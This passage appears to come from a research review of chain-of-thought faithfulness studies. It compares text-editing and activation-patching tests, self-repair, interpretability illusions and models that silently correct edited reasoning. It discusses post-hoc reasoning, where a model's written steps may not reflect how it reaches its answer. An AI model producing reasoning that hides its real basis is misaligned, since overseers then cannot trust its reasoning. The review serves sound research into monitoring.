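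This is closer to intervention accuracy than CMI is, because it requires a particular new value. But for the final answer, Kudo and colleagues count only the source's answer as a success. If a patch carried over just the value of B in the example above, the correct counterfactual answer would be 2 + 6 = 8, but they would record a failure because the source's answer is 7. Their success rates could therefore understate how much the final answer depends on an earlier step. For a patch on the last equation, the rates could overstate this dependence, since the patch may carry over the already computed answer, 7.

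The choice of task explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. A model can use what it knows about football to judge whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible, but it can't recall the value of A in a newly invented set of equations. Kudo and colleagues make this point and note that Cox and colleagues' predictions were weakest on logical deduction, the task most like their own. Differences between the models are unlikely to be the main reason, because both teams tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

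But the usefulness of reasoning can't fully explain how predictable the answers are. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, reasoning helped about as much on sports sentences as on logical deduction, but the answers on sports sentences were far easier to predict in advance. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and also had the most predictable answers. On the same task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 6% of the answers. A low AUC can therefore occur even when the model can reach its answer without written reasoning. The model may represent the answer in a form that the method misses, or compute it only when it has to answer.

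The two studies also test different connections. Cox and colleagues steered the model while it wrote, so the intervention could affect both the reasoning and the answer. Kudo and colleagues fixed the text and asked which parts of it the answer depended on. They say they did not study whether the model's earlier state shapes what it writes. A model could lean towards an answer from the start, write reasoning that supports it, and still take the final answer from the text.

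The anachronism results look like a case of this. The models' answers were almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning, and were usually the same without any reasoning, but reasoning that supported the opposite answer changed 68% of the answers. So a predictable answer isn't necessarily fixed before the reasoning, and calling all such reasoning post-hoc would be too strong.

### Do answers with and without reasoning use the same concepts?

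In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal concepts behind a model's direct answer with those behind its answer after reasoning. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they passed activations from both runs through one shared sparse autoencoder, so a given feature means the same thing in both. They also used reasoning the model had written itself. They tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of maths, logic and science questions.

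The researchers listed the features active in each run at the position where the model gives its answer. If features 3, 8, 12 and 20 are active in the direct run and features 8, 12 and 31 are active in the run with reasoning, the shared features are 8 and 12. The researchers then removed these features from the direct run and measured Δp, the fall in the probability of the answer. If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp would be 0.5.

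Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. The two runs had many features in common, but the amount of overlap predicted the effect poorly. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was usually greatest in the middle to late layers. In a case study, Wang and colleagues also found that the chain of thought didn't always mention the shared concepts that mattered most.

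A large Δp is compatible with post-hoc reasoning, although Wang and colleagues interpret it as evidence of faithful reasoning. It is better evidence that the two answers have something in common. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and they compared the runs at the moment of answering, so some of the shared features could represent that answer. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability even if the model had chosen it first and then written an unrelated justification.

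Keeping only questions with matching answers also removes most of the cases where the model needed its reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in this study, solved ten times as many GSM8K problems with reasoning as without. Their prompts were different, but the questions with matching answers are probably the easier ones in this study too. Δp also measures only degradation.

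### Interventions on text and access to weights

Research with "mechanistic" in its title doesn't always intervene on activations. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) only observe them. To test cause and effect, they put an error into one step of the written reasoning, delete every later step, and measure the change in the model's output. This edit changes the meaning of the reasoning, like the added mistakes in Lanham and colleagues' experiments.

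Their measure compares the logit of the correct answer with that of its closest competitor, and scales the gap to make models comparable. If the edit shrinks the scaled gap from 4 to 1, the score is (4 − 1)/4 × 100 = 75. A score of zero means the edit made no difference, and a negative score means it made the model more confident in the correct answer. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 20.6. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 even though it solved 99% of the puzzles, so it seemed able to reach the correct answer without its reasoning, which seemed to lower its confidence in that answer.

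Ye and colleagues also report that the effect of an edit peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps contribute little. Because each edit removes everything after it, the score reflects both the error and the missing steps. An edit near the end removes few steps, which could account for some of the decline after the peak.

In a task about nested brackets, a classifier predicted the number of brackets still open from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma solved none of the problems. A model's activations can therefore contain information that the model doesn't use to answer.

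Ye and colleagues' test works on any model whose logits are available, but activation patching requires access to the model's internal computation, which in practice means having its weights. Developers of leading commercial models rarely release the weights. They can run such experiments on their own systems, but published results come mainly from small open models, and most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The findings may not carry over to models trained specifically to reason. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, its answers were harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task.

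## What happens when text tests and activation interventions are run on the same problems?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited and patched the same written steps in their lookup problems, which use invented words. Suppose a prompt lists three facts: the dax of Pim is Lorv, the fep of Lorv is Tarn, and the fep of Zibb is Karn. It then asks for the fep of the dax of Pim. The model writes Lorv as step 1 and Tarn as step 2, and answers Tarn.

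For the text test, the researchers would replace Lorv with Zibb, delete everything after it and let the model continue. For the patching test, they would leave the text unchanged and insert activations from a run in which a changed fact had led the model to write Zibb. In both tests, only the predicted answer, Karn, counts as a success.

### Patching and editing the same steps

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only runs with a correct answer in exactly the requested format, which left 224 of the 250 problems for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows:

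| Intervention | Answers that switched to the predicted word |
|---|---|
| Replace the word in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the step at layer 8 (main result) | 76.9% |
| Patch random positions outside the step | 11.3% |
| Patch after the answer | 0% |

Most of the steps Qwen3-4B wrote therefore affected its answer as their content predicts. The patches stopped working by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the model had already read the word by then. Inserting the activations at random positions still produced the target 11.3% of the time. When the researchers inserted a word from an unrelated problem, the model gave that word as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so direct copying isn't the main explanation.

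The researchers could compare the two tests step by step on 851 steps. Their published rates imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Patching succeeds | Patching fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Text editing succeeds** | 640 | 111 |
| **Text editing fails** | 14 | 86 |

Only text editing succeeded on 111 steps, and only patching succeeded on 14, a difference of 97 steps, or 11.4 percentage points. If the tests were equally demanding, these 125 disagreements should split about evenly, and the probability of a split this uneven would be below 10⁻¹⁵. This calculation assumes the steps are independent. Many come from the same problem, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

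This text test is not a paraphrase test, because replacing Lorv with Zibb changes the meaning of the step. The paper's introduction describes behavioural tests as paraphrasing the reasoning, but here a new answer is a sign that the model uses its reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't measure paraphrase consistency, and the 88.2% doesn't show how often Qwen3-4B would keep its answer if its steps were reworded.

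The gap between the tests narrowed from 20.2 points on two-step problems to 6.6 points on six-step problems, mainly because text editing became less effective. Patching worked 75% to 79% of the time at every length, so the text-editing rate must have fallen from at least 95% to between 82% and 86%.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness most on easy problems. But last steps, where the stated word is also the answer, make up half of the steps in a two-step problem and only a sixth in a six-step problem. A model might copy the last word into its answer by reading it from a layer below the patch, which would lower the patching rate mainly on short problems. Separate results for last steps and earlier steps would help settle this.

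### Does text editing overstate faithfulness?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds on faithfulness. This assumes that patching is right when the two tests disagree, but their positive control gives reason to doubt that assumption. In that control, patching the fact in the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time, 5 points below the text-editing rate. If 83% is about the most that patching can achieve here, nearly half of the 11-point gap may come from the limits of patching.

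They also state that patching the steps reached about 96% of this ceiling. Their published rates give slightly less, 93% at layer 8 (76.9/83) and 94% at layer 4 (78.3/83). The ceiling is only approximate, because after a patch to the prompt the model has to write its whole chain of thought again, so it has more chances to make a mistake than after a patch to a late step.

Patching can fail for mechanical reasons that don't affect text editing. The invented words are up to three tokens long. If the original word and its replacement differ in length, the researchers align their ends and cut off the excess, so the model receives part of a word. A patch at layer 8 also leaves the original word in the layers below, whereas a text edit changes every layer.

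Comparing layers shows roughly how much this matters. Patching a very early layer is almost the same as replacing the word in the text, so it should succeed almost as often as text editing, but at layer 4 its success rate was still 10 points lower. Either the model has already used the original word by that layer, or the cut-off words lower the success rate by several points. Repeating the analysis on pairs of words with the same number of tokens would show which.

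Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane object that when an edited step changes the answer, the model may just be re-reading a transcript that has become inconsistent. But re-reading the transcript is how written reasoning would normally influence an answer. If the model looks up the fep of Zibb because the step contains "Zibb", it is using the step. The text test would overstate faithfulness if the model relied on the word only because someone had altered it, and the experiment provides no direct evidence that this happens.

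A text edit is also visible to the model, unlike a patch. A model that noticed the wrong word might go back to the facts in the prompt, but that would lower the text-editing rate, which is already higher than the patching rate. Models also seem to notice edits rarely. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the chains of thought they gave to four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They warned the models about possible changes and asked whether there had been any. Accuracy was mostly just above the 50% expected from guessing, even when they had deleted the second half of the reasoning or substituted another model's. Without the warning, it was no better than chance.

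In another test on exam questions, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step was a paraphrase and asked which one. Every model identified it less than 10% of the time. The models found an irrelevant inserted step much more often, from 42.5% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B. Napa and colleagues didn't test swapped words like Zibb. A model may also respond to a contradiction without reporting it. The models that von Recum and colleagues studied did this when correcting wrong steps.

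The results for Qwen3-1.7B are harder to interpret. Patching succeeded on 54.8% of its steps at the best middle layer, compared with 67.6% for text editing. Patching's success rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that the smaller model's reasoning turns into narration as problems get harder.

However, the text-editing rate was only 9 to 19 points higher across these lengths, so it can't have been above 49% on six-step problems. Both tests therefore succeeded much less often as problems got longer. The model may be ignoring its steps, or it may use the swapped word and then fail to finish the new chain. After a swap at step 1 of 6, it has to complete five more lookups, and a single error counts as a failure. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many failed swaps left the original answer in place. The 83% ceiling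 doesn't help, because it comes from Qwen3-4B.

The two models were also compared on different problems, since 90% of the set qualified for one and 48% for the other. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this selection. The protocol changes one intermediate value, uses a program to calculate the new answer, and scores every response, including those to problems the model originally got wrong. The main analysis counts missing or unreadable answers as failures, and excluding them makes the estimated gap smaller.

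### Opposite results for the same model

Qwen3-4B did well in the lookup experiment but had the lowest score of 11 models on the CoT Mediation Index (CMI), which compares the effect of patching reasoning tokens with that of patching other tokens. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B had one of the highest CMI scores, so the two experiments also rank the models in opposite orders:

| | Lookup experiment | CMI on StrategyQA |
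|---|---|---|
| Problems | Chains of lookups over invented words | 20 yes-or-no questions about the real world |
| Reasoning text | The model's own steps | Facts and sub-questions from the dataset |
| Patched positions | The word stated in one step | All the reasoning tokens |
| Inserted activations | From a run with a different word at that step | From a run without reasoning |
| Measure | Share of answers that switch to a predicted word | Fall in the answer's probability, relative to control tokens |
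| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 0.0000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% | 0.0555 |

The difference in task probably matters most. A model can answer a StrategyQA question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" without reading any supplied facts, which would keep its CMI low. But it can only get the fep of Zibb from the supplied facts.

The two kinds of patch also change the reasoning in different ways. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues remove information from it, and the model can compensate by using the question or its own knowledge. A swap in the lookup experiment supplies a conflicting value, so if the model uses the step at all, the conflict should show in its answer. A CMI of zero can mean that patching the reasoning had no effect, or that patching the control tokens lowered the answer's probability at least as much as patching the reasoning did.

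The choice of layers explains less, because Qwen3-4B's CMI was zero even in the early layers, where patches worked in the lookup experiment.

Neither result therefore justifies calling Qwen3-4B faithful or unfaithful. Separating the effect of the task from that of the metric would require calculating CMI on the lookup problems. The reversed ranking is also a reason for caution about Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's suggestion that faithfulness improves with capability. They acknowledge that two models are not enough to establish a law.

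Measures can also disagree on the same task. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) applied three tests to explanations that Gemma 2 models wrote after answering. In the text test, they inserted a word into the question. A model failed if its answer changed and its explanation didn't mention the word.

The activation test first changes the question so that it calls for a different answer. It then restores the original activations at one token and layer at a time, and measures how much this raises the probability of the original answer and, separately, of the explanation. The score is the similarity between these two patterns of increases. The third test, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

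On a set of commonsense questions, the chat model with 9 billion parameters scored 57 on the text test, 39 on the activation test and 89 on CC-SHAP. The chat model with 27 billion parameters scored 59, 37 and 15. The scales aren't comparable, but the two models scored about the same on the text and activation tests and very differently on CC-SHAP. At all three model sizes, the chat version scored higher than the version without chat training on both the text and activation tests. This agreement is between averages over 100 questions, so it doesn't show that the tests picked out the same explanations. The activation test also doesn't predict a new answer.

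### Rewording questions and patching the failures

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used patching to investigate why rewording changes models' answers. They reworded the questions rather than the reasoning, so their results concern robustness more than faithfulness. They changed the characters' names in 341 GSM8K problems and the format of numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the reworded version.

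For the first 60 flips of each model, the researchers ran the reworded question and replaced the activations at the changed tokens with those from the original question, one layer at a time. They counted a flip as recoverable if patching at least one layer restored the correct answer. In a separate test, they set the MLPs' outputs to zero, one MLP at a time. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately.

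| Model | Flips, names changed | Flips, numbers changed | Flips, all 677 problems | Recovered by patching | Recovered by removing an MLP's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The flip rates are surprisingly high. Mistral flipped on 63.1% of the number problems, so it must have solved at least that share of the originals and failed at least that share of the reworded versions. Without the accuracy on each version, it is hard to rule out an artefact, such as a failure to extract the answer from the output. Flips also exclude problems that went from wrong to right. If these were nearly as common, the models would be unstable in general, and rewording would not be especially harmful.

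Han, Rizk and Santosh conclude that Llama's failures are localised in particular layers, while those of Mistral and Qwen are spread through the network. This is doubtful because the patch recovered none of Qwen's 60 failures. In every model, restoring all the changed tokens in an early layer should nearly turn the reworded question back into the original, which the model had solved, at least when the new name has as many tokens as the old one. The Qwen result therefore suggests a problem with the patch, such as misaligned positions after a change in the number of tokens.

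Removing an MLP's output recovered more of Llama's failures than patching did, even though removal provides no information about how the original question was worded. Many of these answers may have been so close to a tie that almost any disturbance could change them back, and each flipped answer had 32 chances to recover, one per layer. A patch from an unrelated problem would have been a useful control.

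Han, Rizk and Santosh also tried to repair the failures by adding a correction to the activations. This fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. They take this ranking as support for their classification, but even for Llama, whose failures are supposedly localised, the repair failed on about seven out of eight flips.

They also used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next token. The predictions for the original and reworded questions diverged earlier on problems that flipped than on problems that didn't. In Mistral, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average for flipped problems and 11.6 for the others. In Llama, the averages were 13.0 and 14.7. This difference could partly reflect the kind of rewording, because number changes caused more flips than name changes and may also disturb early layers more.

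### Paraphrase and activation changes on the same steps

No published study appears to have measured both IIA and the effect of paraphrasing the reasoning on the same items. The nearest is a set of negative results in an appendix by Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They used maths problems that five reasoning models had solved with a chain of thought but got right at most one time in five without it. They then intervened on a single step, usually a sentence, in four ways:

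- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with filler, such as "Let me think..." followed by dots.
- They replaced it with a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- They replaced its activations with an average from 10 runs in which the same step followed part of an unrelated chain of thought.

The averaged activations keep what the step itself contributes and remove most of the information it has taken from the current problem. If only the step's own content matters, the answer should stay the same, as it should after a paraphrase. This differs from an interchange intervention, which should produce a particular new answer.

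The four interventions had highly correlated effects on accuracy, and in the vast majority of cases none of them changed it meaningfully. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The chains of thought averaged 68 to 191 steps, depending on the model and dataset, so a model could usually reconstruct what one step had contributed. Because even deleting a step rarely affected accuracy, a stable answer after a paraphrase is not evidence that the model relied on the step's meaning. But paraphrasing and averaging generally disturbed the activations of later steps less than deletion and filler did, as one would expect if they preserve more of the step's content.

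In their main experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed many steps from each chain and checked whether the model could still reach the answer. They ordered the removals by gradients, which estimate how strongly each step influences later ones inside the model; by the judgement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read only the text; or at random. Gradient order left 18% to 31% of the steps, random order 22% to 33%, and Gemini's order 31% to 42.5%. Reading the text was thus a poor guide to which steps the model could do without. Gradient order did better than random order for every model and dataset except OLMo-3-7B on one dataset.

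Redundancy is much less of a problem in the lookup experiment, where each step supplies a word that the next one needs. The experiment could include a meaning-preserving edit, but a lookup step is little more than one invented word, which leaves almost nothing to paraphrase. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* already pairs such an edit, as a placebo, with a changed value on the same problem, though neither condition involves activations.

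## When does an activation intervention mislead?

A patch may fail to change the triangle's perimeter from 30 to 34 even though the model was using the hypotenuse it wrote down, or succeed even though the model doesn't use that value without the patch. Both errors affect comparisons like the one in the lookup experiment, where text edits succeeded on 88.2% of Qwen3-4B's steps and patches succeeded on fewer.

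### Later layers can hide a cause

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a damaged one, is one reason an intervention can miss a cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They estimated each layer's importance in two ways. First they calculated how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that output with outputs from other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's output had added. We would expect it to fall by at least that much, because damage to one layer can spread to later ones.

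An activation intervention can understate a layer's effect when later layers compensate for the change. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top answer's logit after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that adds 2 points might seem to add only 0.6.

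McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a small causal model. A component x copies the input u, and the output is x + f, where the backup f is 0 if x equals u and is u otherwise. With an input of 5, x supplies the whole output. If a researcher sets x to 0, f rises to 5 and the output is still 5, so x appears to have no effect.

The replacement activations in this study came from ordinary prompts, so self-repair isn't just a reaction to zeros or noise. It could also pull the answer back towards the original in an interchange intervention, which would count as a failure. But the repair was incomplete, and the researchers replaced only one layer's output at a time. A patch to the residual stream replaces everything earlier layers have written at that position, so later layers would have to recover the old value from other positions in the text.

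Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite directions. The correction gets stronger when the previous layer's contribution does. A patch to one layer's output may therefore lose part of its effect in the next layer. These corrections were more frequent at numbers and punctuation than at ordinary words, so they could matter particularly for written arithmetic.

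### When either of two causes is enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment and shatter it. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. Self-repair is a case of preemption because the backup acts only when the usual component fails.

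Overdetermination in a network can make a neuron seem hardly to matter when it is switched off alone. Suppose two neurons each add 8 to a score that starts at −4, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. With both neurons active, the score is 12 and the probability is almost exactly 1. With only one active, the score is 4 and the probability is still 0.98. With neither active, the score is −4 and the probability is 0.02.

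Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Where overdetermination occurs, he recommends intervening on groups of components, and both removing components where they are active and activating them where they are normally inactive. An interchange intervention helps by replacing a component's value with a new one, but a second copy of the old value can still determine the answer.

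He also warns against assuming that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, changing the first step of a chain of thought can change the second, and changing the second can change the answer, even if changing the first leaves the answer as it was. This could happen if a wrong number in the first step leads the model to check its work in the second and correct the error. To learn whether a step affects the answer, a researcher has to measure that effect directly.

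### When an edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that an intervention can change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. They gave 256 additions of three-digit numbers to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model might not need written steps for such easy sums, so it was unclear whether it used them. The researchers put every chain of thought into the same format. For 111 + 435, the working is "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", and then the model states the sum twice, once as a conclusion and once as a reminder of what to output.

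To test the second sum, they changed the second 511 in the text to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641 instead of 541. They tested the other steps the same way. On average, the model gave the counterfactual output 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total from the line before, it copied the changed number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original total.

They studied the second sum most closely:

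| Intervention on "511 + 30 =" | Next number follows the change |
|---|---|
| Change the first 511 only | 9.4% |
| Change the second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Change both | 100% |
| Change the second, with attention frozen to normal runs | 73.3% |
| Change the second, with attention frozen to edited runs | 14.7% |
| Change the second, with a "doubt" direction subtracted | 56.6% |

An attention pattern is a set of weights that determines how much each position reads from the positions before it. Kang and colleagues recorded the patterns from 20 other additions and imposed them on the 256 problems. The model wrote the counterfactual sum 73.3% of the time with patterns from unedited runs, which made it read from the changed number as it would normally read from the original. The rate was 14.7% with patterns from edited runs, close to the 21.1% the model reached when it could adjust its attention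 freely. Freezing the attention can't explain the difference by itself, because they froze it in both conditions. They infer that the model detects the mismatch and shifts its attention away from the changed number.

The choice of layer made a similar difference. The researchers left the text alone and replaced the activations at the second 511 with those from a run in which a different number belonged there. The model mostly gave the counterfactual sum when they patched layers 5 to 19, and the original sum when they patched earlier or later layers. As in the lookup experiment, late patches probably fail because the model has already read the number. A patch in the first few layers works much like a text edit, and leaves the model many layers to compare the new number with the rest of the working. A middle-layer patch brings in activations from a run with no error, so it may overwrite any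 sign of a mismatch.

To check where the sign of a mismatch might be, Kang and colleagues replaced the activations in every layer up to a given one. They found nearly the same pattern, so leaving the early layers untouched was not essential. The result seemed to depend on whether the patch also replaced the later activations at the edited number, which suggests that the sign is stored at that position.

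A patch that carried over a finished sum could also explain the layer experiment's result. The run that supplied the activations differed from the original only in the hundreds digit of the second number. If the original problem is 204 + 443, for example, its second sum is 604 + 40 = 644. In the other run, the problem is 204 + 243, and its second sum is 404 + 40 = 444. That is also the counterfactual sum, so copying it would count as a success. The experiment with frozen attention avoids this problem because the researchers changed the number in the text and took the attention patterns from unrelated additions, so it is better evidence that the model responds to being edited.

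When both copies of 511 are changed to the same number, the model uses that number every time, even if it contradicts the question. When the copies disagree, the model usually gets the next sum from elsewhere, and Kang and colleagues think it works back from the two numbers in the question. The copies always agree in an ordinary run, so 21.1% is a poor estimate of how often the model normally uses this step. The result also shows that text-editing scores aren't always upper bounds on faithfulness, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane proposed.

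Kang and colleagues conclude that a step can be a real intermediate computation in an ordinary run and lose that role once someone changes it. The 73.3% also comes from an intervention, so it isn't the true rate for ordinary runs either. Freezing attention can itself disrupt the model. On the first sum, patterns from edited runs made the model write apparently random numbers. On the first statement of the total, both kinds of frozen pattern produced fewer counterfactual answers than a plain text edit did. A few other steps behaved like the second sum, but most did so less clearly.

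The researchers also tried to find what marks a number as suspect. Other researchers had found a direction in activation space that makes models backtrack more. Subtracting this direction at the changed number raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference between edited and unedited activations was nearly unrelated to this direction, so the model may signal a mismatch in some other way.

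In a separate experiment, they let the model finish its reasoning after an edit and labelled 60 continuations by hand. In 44, the model openly corrected the error, for example with "Wait". In 2, it followed the error to a wrong answer. In 6, it added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer, such as rewriting 175 as 500 − 325. In the other 8, it worked with the wrong number but gave the right total. The share of continuations with an open correction is 73.3%, which happens to match the table's figure for the share of sums that followed the changed number.

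The corrections are examples of what Mueller describes. The edit changes what the model writes next, and that text affects the answer, but the answer stays the same. A test of the final answer alone would score these corrections the same as the 14 continuations that reached the right total without mentioning the mistake.

### Pathways that are normally silent

An intervention can also make something look like a cause when it isn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers swap one direction within an activation, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, instead of the whole vector.

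Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is always 0, so only the third carries the number from input to output.

A researcher could patch a run on an input of 3 with activations from a run on an input of 5. Replacing the third unit gives hidden values of 3, 0 and 5 and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping the direction that combines the first two units equally instead gives hidden values of 4, 1 and 3 and an output of 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This patch also succeeds, although neither of the units it changes carries the number to the output in a normal run. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and turns it into activity in the second.

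Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences like the one about John and Mary in Zhang and Nanda's tests, which mention two people, repeat one name and should end with the other. It does so partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had found that one MLP, in layer 8, contributes little to this. The researchers patched it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and measured how much of the logit difference between the two names disappeared:

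| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP, found with DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found with DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer, yet patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers and its output has 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions can't affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect vanished, so the remaining part couldn't have produced the full effect by itself. In the residual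 stream, where they think the illusion is less likely, the direction they found kept nearly all of its effect.

The illusory direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, so a researcher who counted counterfactual answers would probably have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because a model can spread a signal over several components, none of which can switch the answer alone. That is a good reason to measure partial effects, but measuring them also makes this illusion easier to mistake for a finding.

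In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of the original paper that appeared at a conference in 2024.

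Their first objection has some force in the toy network. Write w₁ = (1, 0, 1) for the weights from the input to the hidden units and w₂ = (0, 2, 1) for the weights from there to the output. Patching a direction v of length 1 from an input x′ into an input x gives the output

x + (x′ − x)(v · w₁)(v · w₂).

The patch works perfectly whenever the last two brackets multiply to 1. They do so for both the third unit (1 × 1) and the supposedly illusory direction ((1/√2) × (2/√2)). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the faithful one, so the distinction in this example is artificial. They argue that in a real transformer, the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. That makes their distinction more natural there, but it still depends on treating those components as the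 right units of analysis.

Whichever side is right, a direction needs further evidence if intervening on it has a large effect but intervening on the whole component that contains it has none. Swapping whole activations at a written step, as in the lookup experiment, doesn't involve selecting a direction.

### Activations the model never produces

In the toy network, the second unit is 0 in every normal run and 1 after the patch. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* showed that adding noise can disrupt a model by creating unusual activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that three gentler methods create them too. These are patching along an average difference between two conditions, editing with sparse autoencoders, and DAS. With each method, the patched activations were further from natural ones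 than two sets of natural activations were from each other, as measured by Earth Mover's Distance (roughly, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another). Patching can create unusual activations even when the patched model behaves as predicted.

Replacing activations with their average can also create a combination that the model never produces. Mueller gives an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, but their average is at its centre.

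An unusual activation isn't enough to invalidate an experiment, however. Patching a hypotenuse of 17 into a problem with legs of 5 and 12 creates an impossible triangle, and the prediction of 34 depends on that combination. Interchange interventions often create such conflicts on purpose. They can mislead if the model responds to the conflict itself, as GPT-OSS-20B seemed to do with the changed sums, or if the patch activates a normally inactive pathway. A distance measure can indicate this risk, but it can't distinguish harmless unusual activations from misleading ones.

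### Maps that do the work themselves

Researchers need an alignment map to swap a variable that is spread over many neurons. The map translates activations into the variables of the hypothesised algorithm and back. The rotation in DAS is one such map. Most researchers use linear maps because they expect models to represent concepts linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

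Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the maps can be arbitrarily powerful, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. A perfect IIA would then give no information about which algorithm the network uses.

A small example shows how a map can do this. Suppose a network adds two positive numbers, a and b, and a site in it simply holds both. Someone proposes that the network instead computes their product P = ab and their difference D = b − a, and then outputs √(D² + 4P). This is a strange way to add, but it always gives the right sum, because (b − a)² + 4ab = (a + b)². To test the hypothesis, the researcher needs to swap P:

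1. The base is 3 + 4 = 7, with a product of 12 and a difference of 1.
2. The source is 2 + 10 = 12, with a product of 20.
3. After the swap, the product is 20 and the difference is still 1, so the hypothesis predicts √(1 + 80) = 9.
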